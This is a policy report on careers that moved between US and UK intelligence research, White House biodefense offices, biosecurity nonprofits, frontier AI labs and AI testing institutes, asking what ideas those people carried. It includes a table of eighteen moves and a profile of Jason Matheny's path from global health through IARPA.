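# Career moves between intelligence, biodefense and AI safety institutions, and what the people who moved carried with them

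## The institutions, the question and what a career can show

Since about 2009, a small number of people have moved between intelligence research agencies, the White House, biosecurity nonprofits, think tanks, AI companies and the government institutes that test AI models. Some started in biosecurity, the work of preventing the deliberate misuse or accidental release of dangerous biological agents, or in biodefense, the government's work to detect, deter and respond to biological attack. Others were already worried about AI when they entered government. In this report, a mover is anyone who has held posts in at least two of these kinds of institution.

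When a biosecurity expert joins an AI company, or someone worried about AI joins the White House, which ideas do they bring with them? AI companies and offices in the British and American governments now test AI models for biological danger, so ideas have clearly passed between the fields. People who changed jobs may have brought them, but ideas also spread through published papers, grants and contracts, and a list of someone's jobs doesn't show which way an idea spread.

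### What the institutions do and whom they hire

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies, on subjects from quantum computing and applied AI to biotechnology. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Most of its work starts with its programme managers. A programme manager conceives a research programme, sets its milestones and tests, and oversees it from start to finish, according to an ODNI vacancy notice. *Quantum Leaps*, an article in Trajectory magazine, describes how IARPA recruits programme managers from universities, industry, the national laboratories and other federal agencies. They must be able to get a Top Secret clearance.

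Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on science and coordinate research policy across agencies. Blevins and Roan (2023), in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, found that OSTP's budget covered the equivalent of 26 full-time staff in fiscal 2022 and an estimated 42 in 2023, while a staff list from October 2022 had 136 names. Most of the difference seems to be borrowed staff. A breakdown from February 2020 adds up to 71 people, including 34 detailees (civil servants on loan from other agencies).

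The National Security Council (NSC), also in the White House, coordinates foreign and security policy between departments. It also borrows staff because it has little money to hire its own, as The Daily Signal's *Inside Trump's Shake-Up of the National Security Council* explains. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put its staff at about 350 in May 2025, just before a cut to roughly half. A White House can send borrowed staff, known as detailees, away quickly. Two days into the new administration, in January 2025, the national security adviser had told about 160 of them to work from home, according to Associated Press' *White House sidelines 160 National Security Council detailees as it reviews staffing* (2025).

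The national laboratories employ bench scientists and weapons specialists and have facilities that an AI company does not. In a study with OpenAI, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory put non-experts in a real biological laboratory and had AI guide them through engineering *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin and then purifying the insulin. OpenAI supplied the models, and Los Alamos designed the experiment. Such studies examine uplift, the ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what other tools already give. The scientists concluded that AI can make novices more skilled at complex experiments. Because insulin is a harmless stand-in, the result applies to weapons only by analogy.

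Biosecurity nonprofits and university centres, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, study outbreaks and attacks and write policy proposals. One of their regular causes is synthesis screening, the practice of checking synthetic DNA and RNA orders for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers. They hire physicians, biologists and former officials. Much of their money comes from philanthropy, and one large funder, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025), has also funded much work on AI risk.

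A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. Its biological safety team tests whether those models could help someone cause biological harm and works on safeguards, so it needs both biologists and machine-learning engineers. When OpenAI announced its work with Los Alamos, it planned to test how GPT-4o, now an old model, could assist people in a physical laboratory through vision and voice. It tied the study to its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for measuring dangerous capabilities.

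Governments have built their own testing bodies. Britain's, UK AISI, began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. According to the institute's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, its chemical and biological team wants people from machine learning, molecular biology, chemistry, biosecurity and threat assessment, all of whom must pass Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance.

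The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the priorities. The page's title is CAISI's newest name, adopted after President Trump told agencies in September 2026 to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", an order described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). One of the center's six teams covers chemistry and biology. None of the six was hiring at the end of September 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

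### How people move

The simplest way to move between these institutions is to take an ordinary job. US agencies hiring for scarce skills can use direct-hire authority, which lets them skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants. NIST used this authority to look for someone to join CAISI and evaluate biological AI models, such as those that predict or design molecules. NIST could extend the post for up to four years.

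IARPA's *It Starts With Your Ideas!* says programme managers are expected to serve three to five years, so that the agency has a constant supply of fresh thinking. More than a hundred people have held the post. Because all programme managers leave, a departure from IARPA is not a sign of a quarrel or a change of heart.

An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) is a temporary federal post for someone who stays employed by a university, a nonprofit or another eligible body. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the federal personnel office (OPM), allows up to two years and an extension of two more. The agency and the home employer sign a written agreement that covers goals, pay and supervision. They negotiate how to split the cost, and the agency may cover all, some or none of it. The guidance suggests that whichever side benefits more should pay more.

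The assignee normally works under the host agency's managers. Assignees may run a project and hand out tasks, but they may not give federal staff their annual ratings or discipline them. Conflict-of-interest law applies to assignees, including the ban on taking part in matters where their home organisation has a financial interest. If the home employer ends their employment, the assignment ends at once. The guidance also tells agencies not to use the scheme for career changes, so assignees are formally expected to return to their home organisation.

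The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives the example of Ben Buchanan, who went to the White House on an IPA assignment from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank founded in 2019. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly. Buchanan says he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

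Commercial companies cannot send people this way, as Blevins and Roan point out. An employee of a frontier lab who wants a government post has to resign or find another route, while an employee of an eligible nonprofit that depends on a technology investor's donations does not. The scheme is also used less than the debate about it might suggest. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit for Congress, looked at four departments and agencies that seemed likely to use it often, and found that people on loan from outside made up less than 1 percent of their civilian staff. At OSTP in February 2020, 4 out of 71 staff were on loan, or about 6 percent.

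Fellowships work similarly, mostly for younger people. Academic societies or foundations often pay the salary, and the fellow advises a government office for about a year. Most of the trouble with both fellowships and IPA assignments comes from outside money. In the best-known dispute, which Blevins and Roan recount, Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave money to the Federation of American Scientists that supported the salaries of more than two dozen Biden officials, at least two of whom worked at OSTP on IPA assignments. Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, denied undue influence, saying that 20 other organisations and initiatives had contributed to the same fund and that the law behind OSTP allows the office to draw on outside help.

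Expertise can move between institutions without anyone changing jobs, through advisory seats and contracts. Advisory seats carry little power. In May 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee urged the president to appoint a chief technology officer immediately, but by late July he had nominated nobody. In October 2025 CAISI chose Signature Science (2025), a company in Texas, for an agreement worth up to $3 million to develop benchmarks of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. A contract like this can bring expertise in biological threats into AI testing without appearing on anyone's CV.

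### Two kinds of idea

A biosecurity norm is a working rule of the biosecurity field. The clearest example is graded containment, which requires laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous agents and to have those precautions in place before work begins. Microbiologists may handle a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* on an open bench, at biosafety level 1. Ebola virus requires level 4, with filtered air and either sealed cabinets or full protective suits. If an AI company tied its security measures to the measured danger of its models, and wrote the rule down before the dangerous model existed, its rule would closely resemble this norm. Other norms include reviewing dual-use research (work that could be used for harm as well as good) and restraint in publishing hazardous details.

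AI-risk framing means presenting advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe that should be reported, tested or licensed. For example, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, a comment in *Nature* by Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), opens with the Los Alamos evaluations of GPT-4o, in which people asked the model for help with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive in culture. The same facts could support an article about laboratory training, so presenting them as evidence about pandemics is a choice of frame, though it may well be the right one.

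Two of the five signatories, Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby, came from the leadership of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. So AI-risk framing can come from biosecurity experts, and knowing the field a person trained in is not enough to tell which kind of idea they carried.

### Why a CV is weak evidence

A CV shows where and when someone had the opportunity to influence an institution's work, but it is much worse at showing whether they did. One reason is that employers choose people who already fit. In May 2026, a job board listed NIST's vacancy for a *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* at CAISI. Applicants needed a current Top Secret clearance and a year's experience applying biology or a related field to this kind of evaluation. CAISI had plainly decided to run such evaluations before it advertised, and whoever got the job would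 mostly have continued their previous work.

IARPA is a harder case because its applicants must pitch a new research programme in two pages and the agency judges them partly on the pitch, so they do bring the idea with them. Even so, the agency chooses among the pitches and presumably rejects any that meet no intelligence need.

Employers also change for reasons unrelated to the people they hire. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary renamed it and dropped the word "safety". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as largely unchanged. Someone who compared staff lists with office names would therefore see a change of direction when mostly the name had changed. AI models also improved enormously over these years, which would have pushed any testing office towards more work on biology, whoever ran it.

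Public biographies also leave things out. ODNI's notice bars applicants from putting classified information in a résumé, and junior work tends to be dropped as people rise. IARPA's *Our People* gives later posts for only seven IARPA alumni, including former directors. These are the successful ones, and most of them went on to defence or intelligence posts rather than AI safety. Government records are incomplete too. GAO found that OPM lacks complete data on IPA assignments and so does not know how often agencies use them.

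People in politics still treat a career as proof of whose interests someone serves. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that AI experts on IPA assignments might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders, naming Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of CSET's funding. The Washington Examiner, a critic of the arrangement, concedes that such ties do not show that a think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often back people who already agree with them. In 2026 the White House seems to have reasoned as Cruz did when it removed a CAISI director after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk relays.

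Careers do supply dates. If a company had written a rule before the biosecurity expert arrived, the expert did not bring it. If a practice stopped soon after its sponsor left, it had probably never become established, though a new president or a budget cut could also have ended it. These dates can support or weaken four views of what the movers did.

The first view is that people who changed institutions brought biosecurity norms into AI companies and AI testing. The second is that they brought AI-risk framing into national security, where officials had until then thought about AI mainly as a matter of competition and military advantage. The third is that funders were responsible, because they paid for both the posts and the ideas, and the moves were a by-product of that funding. The fourth is that companies and governments were reacting to what the models could do, and would have done much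 the same whoever they had hired.

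## Who moved where

Two of the four views depend on which way people moved. One is that staff carried biosecurity norms into AI, which requires that biosecurity experts took jobs at AI companies or testing bodies. The other is that staff carried AI-risk framing into national security, which requires that people already worried about AI went into government. The public biographies of fifteen people who moved show many more moves from biology and security into AI than in the other direction. However, several of those moves fit that pattern less well than they first appear to, and most of the White House biosecurity officials among the fifteen never joined an AI company.

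### From biosecurity research into AI testing

Jonas Sandbrink studies the biological risks of AI and synthetic biology at the University of Oxford. According to his biography at the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, he recently served as Biological Security Advisor at the UK Cabinet Office and also worked as a biosecurity adviser for Google DeepMind. The biography has no dates for either post and does not mention UK AISI. He may have advised DeepMind while still at Oxford, and may never have been on its staff.

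Before he advised anyone, he worked on preventing catastrophic biological risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was at least as well known for its research on AI risk. He could have come across both sets of ideas there, which makes it less clear that he carried something from one field to the other.

Anjali Gopal has a PhD in bioengineering from Berkeley. According to *Ms Anjali Gopal*, a profile from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), her earlier work included detecting new pandemics through wastewater and, during Covid-19, disinfecting protective equipment for reuse. In 2024, while a research scientist at MIT, she signed a letter for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in response to NIST's request for comments under President Biden's executive order on AI. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan recommended rigorous evaluation of models before release, checks on customers'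 identities, and specific guidelines for biological design tools, the AI systems that biologists use to design molecules.

The same year, she co-wrote a paper on the WMDP benchmark, which measures how much hazardous knowledge a model has. The paper also covers "unlearning", a way to remove such knowledge after training. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists the paper among its publications.

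In August 2025 Gopal was a co-author of a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from training data and trained new models from scratch on what was left. The models' accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to a random baseline, while they kept their useful abilities. The post gives no job titles, so it confirms that Gopal did research with Anthropic but not when she joined or in what role. Her subject had hardly changed since 2024, when she worked on removing dangerous knowledge from finished models.

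Kevin Esvelt, an MIT professor and co-founder of SecureBio who signed the same letter to NIST, disclosed in the acknowledgements of *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) that he had worked with Anthropic on evaluations through MIT. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, spent ten days in spring 2024 as an "expert research participant" for OpenAI, according to the committee biographies for the National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use*. Neither counts as a mover, and a search for job changes would miss both, but either could still have taught a company something.

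Gronvall's committee also included Heidi Howard, who headed Google DeepMind's CBRN evaluations for language models at the time. She is a bioethicist with a PhD in molecular genetics, and since 2008 she has studied the ethical, legal and social side of new biomedical technologies, such as genetic tests sold directly to consumers. She kept her post as an associate professor at University College Cork. There is no sign in her CV that she brought biosecurity norms to DeepMind's evaluations, if they follow such norms.

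Two senior managers at UK AISI have some background in health emergencies. One of them, Konstantin Sietzy, worked on health security and pandemic preparedness at the consulting firm McKinsey for just under a decade, according to AIDAQ's speaker biography, *Konstantin Sietzy*. He then briefly helped the EU AI Office set up its safety unit. At UK AISI he first ran recruitment and operations, and he now leads a research unit that evaluates frontier models and develops ways to limit their effects on society.

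Nate Burnikell, the institute's chief strategy officer, worked on the government's COVID-19 Taskforce. His government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, also lists work on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees and in a supply chain unit, so he looks more like a civil servant who takes on urgent jobs than a biosecurity expert. He was head of safety at the Foundation Model Taskforce before it became UK AISI in 2023.

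### From defence and intelligence research into AI

Adam Russell, a social anthropologist, joined the US government in 2009 and became a programme manager at IARPA. In July 2015 he moved to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's larger equivalent, according to DARPA's *Dr. Adam Russell*. His programmes dealt mainly with human behaviour. One was meant to find signals of whether a person can be trusted, and another to measure how much confidence published research deserves.

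Adam Russell moved into AI testing roughly five years after he left DARPA. In between, he was chief scientist at an intelligence research laboratory at the University of Maryland, and then directed the AI division of the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced him as chief vision officer of the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and NIST's official page for the appointment, *Adam Russell* (2024), dates from March of that year. His job was to shape the institute's strategy and explain it to outsiders.

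Russell held the post on an IPA assignment, staying on a university's staff while he helped the government start something new. It was the second of three such assignments listed in the Information Sciences Institute's *Adam Russell*. On the first, from Maryland, he helped launch ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, and that experience was his most obvious qualification for a new AI institute. On the third, he leads an initiative called X-Labs at the National Science Foundation.

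Dewey Murdick also started at IARPA, where he co-founded an office for anticipatory intelligence, which means forecasting events. He was then deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, and later ran science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy. He joined CSET as its founding director of data science and became its executive director, according to CSET's *Dewey Murdick*. That biography lists no post at a US government AI institute. He influenced government from outside, through testimony to Congress, briefings and data tools. Helen Toner succeeded him in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025).

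Both men's careers involved forecasting. Russell helped launch INFER, a platform that pools many people's predictions and has since moved to RAND, a large policy research organisation. CSET ran its own crowd-forecasting pilot, Foretell. The debate about whether movers carried biosecurity norms or AI-risk framing may have overlooked forecasting methods, which are what IARPA's alumni most visibly took with them.

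Samantha Arnett made the most direct move from national security to a frontier lab. She held senior posts at ODNI, on the NSC staff, at US Special Operations Command and at the State Department. She is now OpenAI's CBRN investigator, according to the committee biographies for the National Academies' *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*. Arnett has a doctorate in bio-organic chemistry. Her work seems to have changed little. In government she led teams that assessed weapons threats, and at OpenAI she leads investigations into possible misuse of its models for such weapons.

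Alexander Titus is a weaker case. He was the Defense Department's first assistant director for biotechnology before he led work at Google Cloud on AI and life sciences products for government customers. Google owns a frontier lab, but his job was commercial, and his National Academies biography does not mention any testing of models. He then joined Colossal Biosciences, a company that wants to bring back extinct animals.

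### Out of the White House

Stephanie (Steph) Guerra is the clearest example of someone who went from White House biosecurity to AI testing. She is a molecular biologist and was senior policy adviser for biosecurity at OSTP, according to *Bio*, an NCMBC event biography. She then headed strategic partnerships at CAISI and led its efforts to evaluate the national security risks of advanced AI. She now leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology. Her National Academies biography lists the posts in that order and lists no job at a frontier lab.

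Aspen Security Forum's undated profile, *Stephanie Guerra*, makes the order of her jobs unclear. It lists her at RAND, with OSTP as her most recent previous employer, and omits CAISI. She may have worked at RAND twice, before and after CAISI, or the profile may have left out a job. The order matters to anyone who wants to attribute her work at CAISI to her experience in either White House biosecurity policy or think-tank research.

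Beth Cameron has moved in and out of the White House more often than anyone else in this section. From 2010 to 2013 she worked at the Defense Department, where she directed the office for Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme that secures and destroys dangerous weapons and materials abroad. She then became senior director for global health security and biodefense on the NSC staff and helped launch the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to prepare for outbreaks. According to COVID Collaborative's *Beth Cameron*, she went from there to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) as vice president for biology.

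In January 2021 Cameron returned to the same senior director post, which R. Timothy Ziemer had left in 2018, and stayed until February 2022. These dates come from Wikipedia's *Elizabeth Cameron*, a weaker source than an official record. She later advised the US Agency for International Development and became a professor at Brown University. The Brown Pandemic Center's *Elizabeth (Beth) Cameron, Ph.D* describes her as a senior adviser.

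The biographies list no job for Cameron at a frontier lab. Her connection with AI is through NTI's AIxBio Global Forum, where she is a member, and the advisory board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government. Guerra signed NTI's *AI x Bio Statement* (2025), which came out of the same forum, as a former OSTP official. Other signatories included Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Guerra, Cameron and Arnett also sit on the same National Academies committee. Groups like these let people in biosecurity and AI hear each other's views without changing jobs.

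Other White House biosecurity officials mostly stayed in biosecurity. David Stiefel rose from director for biodefense to acting senior director in Cameron's old directorate, then went to NTI as she had, according to NTI's *David Stiefel*. Nikki Romanik, a physician, was deputy director and chief of staff of the White House's pandemic preparedness office. BIO's *Nikki Romanik*, a conference biography, lists her later roles as a fellow at Brown and co-founder of the company BioRadar.

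Georgia Lagoudas advised OSTP on biotechnology and the bioeconomy from 2021 to 2023. By early 2024 she was advising a biomanufacturing company and a nonprofit that promotes alternative proteins, according to her CV (Brown University, 2024).

David Relman moved in the opposite direction. He was a senior fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) when he was appointed to the White House pandemic office. CISAC's *David Relman appointed to serve for the Office of Pandemic Preparedness* announced the appointment. He and Cameron, who returned from NTI, are the only ones of the fifteen whose biographies show a move from outside government into the White House.

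### The national laboratories

None of the fifteen movers came from a national laboratory. The laboratories worked with AI companies through joint evaluations, such as the insulin study by OpenAI and Los Alamos. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot of this kind. All four authors list only Los Alamos affiliations, and one belongs to the laboratory's National Security AI Office, so Los Alamos had its own staff working on AI.

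The team recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never done laboratory biology and randomly split them into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use ChatGPT o1, which is now an old model. The task again involved engineering *E. coli*, this time to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, and took about three days. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

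After a second attempt, four of the five participants with ChatGPT had finished. The paper gives a total of three for the other group but describes only two successes, one on the first attempt and one on the second. Ten people are too few for a statistically significant result either way, and experts helped participants who got stuck. The team concluded that the results were consistent with uplift and that researchers could measure uplift in a real laboratory. In early trials, the team used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound, and it often told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

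The study is better evidence of how norms spread than of how dangerous o1 was. Romero-Severson and colleagues used a harmless task in place of dangerous work, kept participants under observation and had the laboratory's human-subjects board approve the design beforehand. They advise future evaluators to seek formal review even where the law doesn't require it. Their paper offered AI evaluators this practice from laboratory science without anyone having to change employers.

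Advisory seats also link these institutions. Cameron sits on a group that advises Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on bioresilience. Laboratory scientists could have joined AI companies without appearing in the fifteen biographies, because a bench scientist is less likely than a White House official to have a public profile.

### What employers ask for

Recruitment notices show what an institution wanted before the new person arrived. According to the AI Security Institute's *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio*, UK AISI's chemical and biological team assesses what AI can do in scientific research and in chemical and biological misuse, and tests whether safeguards work. The institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which had a deadline of 6 September 2026, was for a specialist in biological models. Two years earlier, SecureBio had asked NIST to treat biological design tools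 separately, and NIST has also recruited for this specialism. The notices don't show whether SecureBio's advice influenced this recruitment.

Anthropic has advertised for biologists to join its Frontier Red Team, which attacks the company's models to find out what harm they could do. The notice, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*, covers risks in biosecurity, cybersecurity and the autonomy of AI systems. In a longer copy, Anthropic says suitable candidates include "a biologist who's concerned about the implications of AI development" and an academic who researches biosecurity defence. The work includes discussing threats with national security experts and briefing governments.

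In the notice, Anthropic asks for concern about AI as well as knowledge of biology. Before starting the job, a biologist who fits that description already accepts at least part of the case for worrying about AI, so if they later voice concern, that would not show that the company changed their mind. Anthropic also ties the job to biosecurity risks "as outlined in our Responsible Scaling Policy", its rules for matching safeguards to the danger of its models. The rules existed before anyone was hired for this job, though an earlier recruit or outside adviser may have helped write them.

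By July 2026 Anthropic was also advertising for a biological safety research scientist to design systems that detect harmful behaviour and prevent misuse by sophisticated attackers (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI offered at least $460,000 a year plus equity for a research lead on chemical and biological risk who would make "decisive calls" on technical trade-offs, according to Upstarts Media, a technology news outlet. Google DeepMind had posted a job for a biosecurity research scientist more than a year before that report. Upstarts Media also reports that the labs already employ former government agents and counter-terrorism experts.

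### Counting the moves

Each move has its own row in the table, so Cameron appears three times and Guerra twice. "Not given" means the biography has no date for the move.

| Person | Earlier post | Later post | Date | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas Sandbrink | University of Oxford | Google DeepMind (adviser) | Not given | Biosecurity to AI | European Leadership Network |
| Anjali Gopal | MIT | Research with Anthropic (title unconfirmed) | 2024–2025 | Biosecurity to AI | Chen and colleagues |
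| Stephanie Guerra | OSTP | CAISI | Not given | Biosecurity to AI | National Academies |
| Heidi Howard | University College Cork (post kept) | Google DeepMind | Not given | Bioethics to AI | National Academies |
| Konstantin Sietzy | McKinsey, then EU AI Office | UK AISI | Not given | Health security to AI | AIDAQ |
| Nate Burnikell | COVID-19 Taskforce and other government posts | UK AISI and its predecessor | By 2023 | Civil service to AI | *Nate Burnikell* |
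| Adam Russell | IARPA and DARPA, then two universities | US AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Intelligence and defence to AI | Information Sciences Institute |
| Samantha Arnett | ODNI, NSC staff and other security posts | OpenAI | Not given | Intelligence and defence to AI | National Academies |
| Alexander Titus | Defense Department | Google Cloud | Not given | Defence to AI | National Academies |
| Dewey Murdick | IARPA, then Homeland Security and Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | CSET | About 2019 | Intelligence to think tank | CSET |
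| Stephanie Guerra | CAISI | RAND | Not given | AI testing to think tank | National Academies |
| Beth Cameron | NSC staff | NTI | Before 2021 | White House to nonprofit | COVID Collaborative |
| Beth Cameron | NTI | NSC staff | January 2021 | Nonprofit to White House | Wikipedia |
| Beth Cameron | NSC staff, then USAID | Brown University | After February 2022 | White House to university | National Academies |
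| David Stiefel | NSC staff | NTI | Not given | White House to nonprofit | NTI |
| Georgia Lagoudas | OSTP | Adviser to a nonprofit and a company | 2023–2024 | White House to nonprofit and company | Brown University |
| Nikki Romanik | White House pandemic office | Brown University, then BioRadar | Not given | White House to university and company | BIO |
| David Relman | Stanford University | White House pandemic office | 2023 or later | University to White House | CISAC |

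Of the eighteen moves, nine led into AI companies or AI testing, seven into think tanks, nonprofits, universities or other companies, and two into the White House. Of the nine people who moved into AI, three came from biosecurity, three from intelligence or defence, and three from bioethics, health consulting or the general civil service. Nobody in the table left a frontier lab for the White House or an intelligence agency.

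The totals depend heavily on who counts as a mover. Howard, Sietzy, Burnikell and Titus fit the definition only loosely, and without them the moves into AI drop from nine to five, fewer than the seven into nonprofits and similar places. Adding Jason Matheny, Jeff Alstott and Ben Buchanan, who all took White House posts, would raise the moves into the White House from two to five. These three matter most to the view that movers brought AI-risk framing into national security, which the table alone barely supports.

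The fifteen are also a poor sample of everyone who moved. Five of the biographies come from two National Academies committees, which choose established experts, and several others come from conferences and university websites. These sources are more likely to include a White House official who joins a nonprofit, because the new job requires a public profile, than an intelligence analyst who joins a testing institute and may need to avoid publicity.

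The table probably undercounts moves from intelligence and weapons work into AI, by an unknown amount. UK AISI has about 100 staff, including weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, and it recruits from the British intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The table includes only two of its staff, both senior managers, and neither came from an intelligence agency. The weapons inspectors would be among the most likely to have brought biosecurity norms with them.

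The fifteen are also not independent of one another. Sandbrink and Gopal held the same two fellowships, one in biosecurity at Johns Hopkins and one on ending bioweapons at the Council on Strategic Risks, a small Washington nonprofit. Guerra was also a fellow at the council. All three later moved from biosecurity to AI work, and they may have picked up similar ideas about AI at the council or already held them when they applied.

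## From IARPA to the White House to RAND: Jason Matheny and his colleagues

Jason Matheny, Jeff Alstott and Ben Buchanan all worked in the Biden White House, where Matheny hired Buchanan. Alstott later worked under Matheny at RAND. Matheny has worked in public health, biosecurity and intelligence research, and at a think tank, the White House and RAND. He has explained his moves in talks and interviews over several years, so readers can compare what he said he wanted with the money, plans and jobs he controlled.

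### From global health to engineered viruses

In a talk at Harvard, Matheny (2017) said that he had meant to become an architect until he found a 1993 World Bank report on health. It compared the cost of health programmes per year of healthy life saved. Some could save a life for less than about $1,000, and the best programmes were far more cost-effective than the worst. He went into global health instead and worked for several years on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, mainly in South Asia.

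In 2002 Matheny was working on an HIV prevention programme in India when news broke that scientists had built a poliovirus from scratch, according to RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022). He and his colleagues, some of whom had spent decades working to eradicate smallpox, feared that someone would use the technique to recreate smallpox or the 1918 influenza, or to make a virus worse than any in nature. Polio didn't worry him much, because vaccines existed.

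Matheny began reading about the risks of biotechnology and kept coming across Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. The office studies security problems that may be decades away. Matheny emailed Marshall, who invited him to meet in Washington, and this was his introduction to national security. Marshall was already urging caution about biotechnology, so at least one Pentagon office was considering its dangers before Matheny arrived.

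In an interview on the Business for Good Podcast, *From Cultivated Meat to National Security*, Matheny explained how his worry about viruses became a worry about human survival. People had lived through natural pandemics such as the 1918 influenza, which killed between 50 and 100 million, but had never faced a virus that was almost always fatal, like rabies, and as contagious as measles, which each patient passes to more than ten others. He saw no reason in principle why a virus couldn't have both traits.

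Matheny decided to work on threats that would give humanity no second chance. He considered biological weapons more worrying than nuclear ones, partly because they are cheaper, the knowledge is easier to get, and they reproduce.

His work on engineered viruses led him to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he thought about the risks of emerging technologies more broadly. Before joining the government, he also worked at the Center for Biosecurity and the Applied Physics Laboratory, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny*. In the 2017 talk, he first mentions AI when describing his time at IARPA. He seems to have moved from biology to catastrophic risk in general, and only then to AI.

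### Why he joined IARPA

Matheny joined IARPA in about 2009. He told a Harvard audience that he hadn't thought he was especially smart at research and wanted to direct more money to smarter people, such as Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute. He wanted a budget for risk assessment, forecasting, biological, nuclear and cyber security, and studies of future risks from autonomous weapons and "AI accidents".

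His later explanations are narrower. RAND's profile says he joined IARPA to develop better ways of detecting biological weapons, and he gave the Business for Good Podcast much the same reason. He may well have had both aims. But his 2017 audience were effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of them were interested in AI risk. He was also speaking about eight years after he decided to join. The talk is good evidence that he cared about AI accidents in 2017, but weaker evidence that they were among his reasons for joining.

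Matheny recommended government jobs to the audience, reasoning that someone with a 10 percent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision influences, on average, $1 billion of spending. He said that even junior staff in the White House budget office and on the congressional committees that approve budgets could have this kind of effect. His calculation leaves out the possibility that they would make the decision worse.

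He also advised people to keep moving between government, industry, universities and nonprofits, because each needed knowledge from the others. He argued that a government staffed entirely by people who had joined straight from school couldn't adopt the best practices of industry or academia. While still head of a US intelligence research agency, he was recruiting from a movement that took global catastrophic risks unusually seriously, and he asked anyone interested in those risks or in national security to contact him because he needed the help.

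### Budgets, questions and plans

An IARPA programme manager controls a budget of tens of millions of dollars. Matheny gave the example of John Julias, a biologist who had more than $50 million for a programme on screening DNA sequences. IARPA spent about a quarter of that money on testing whether the work succeeded. Matheny said agency directors could control hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

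Much of Matheny's own early work was on forecasting. He became interested after reading Philip Tetlock's research, which found that many expert forecasts of world events were little better than chance. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, he explained why averaging many people's forecasts helps. Each forecast contains some truth, some random error and some systematic bias. The random errors tend to cancel out, and many of the biases do too if the forecasters have different information and ways of thinking.

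IARPA tested this with tournaments in which tens of thousands of people predicted real events. The most accurate method was to find a group of consistently good forecasters and average their answers, which worked better than picking the single best forecaster.

From about 2009 to 2019, thousands of US intelligence analysts used crowd-forecasting tools that came out of IARPA's work. By the time Statecraft interviewed him, Matheny knew of no similar effort in the US agencies. He blamed managers, who he said had little reason to keep such work going without protection from their superiors and a dedicated budget. The idea lasted longer in Britain, where Matheny had never worked in intelligence. British intelligence had started its own version, called Cosmic Bazaar, which he said IARPA's work had prompted.

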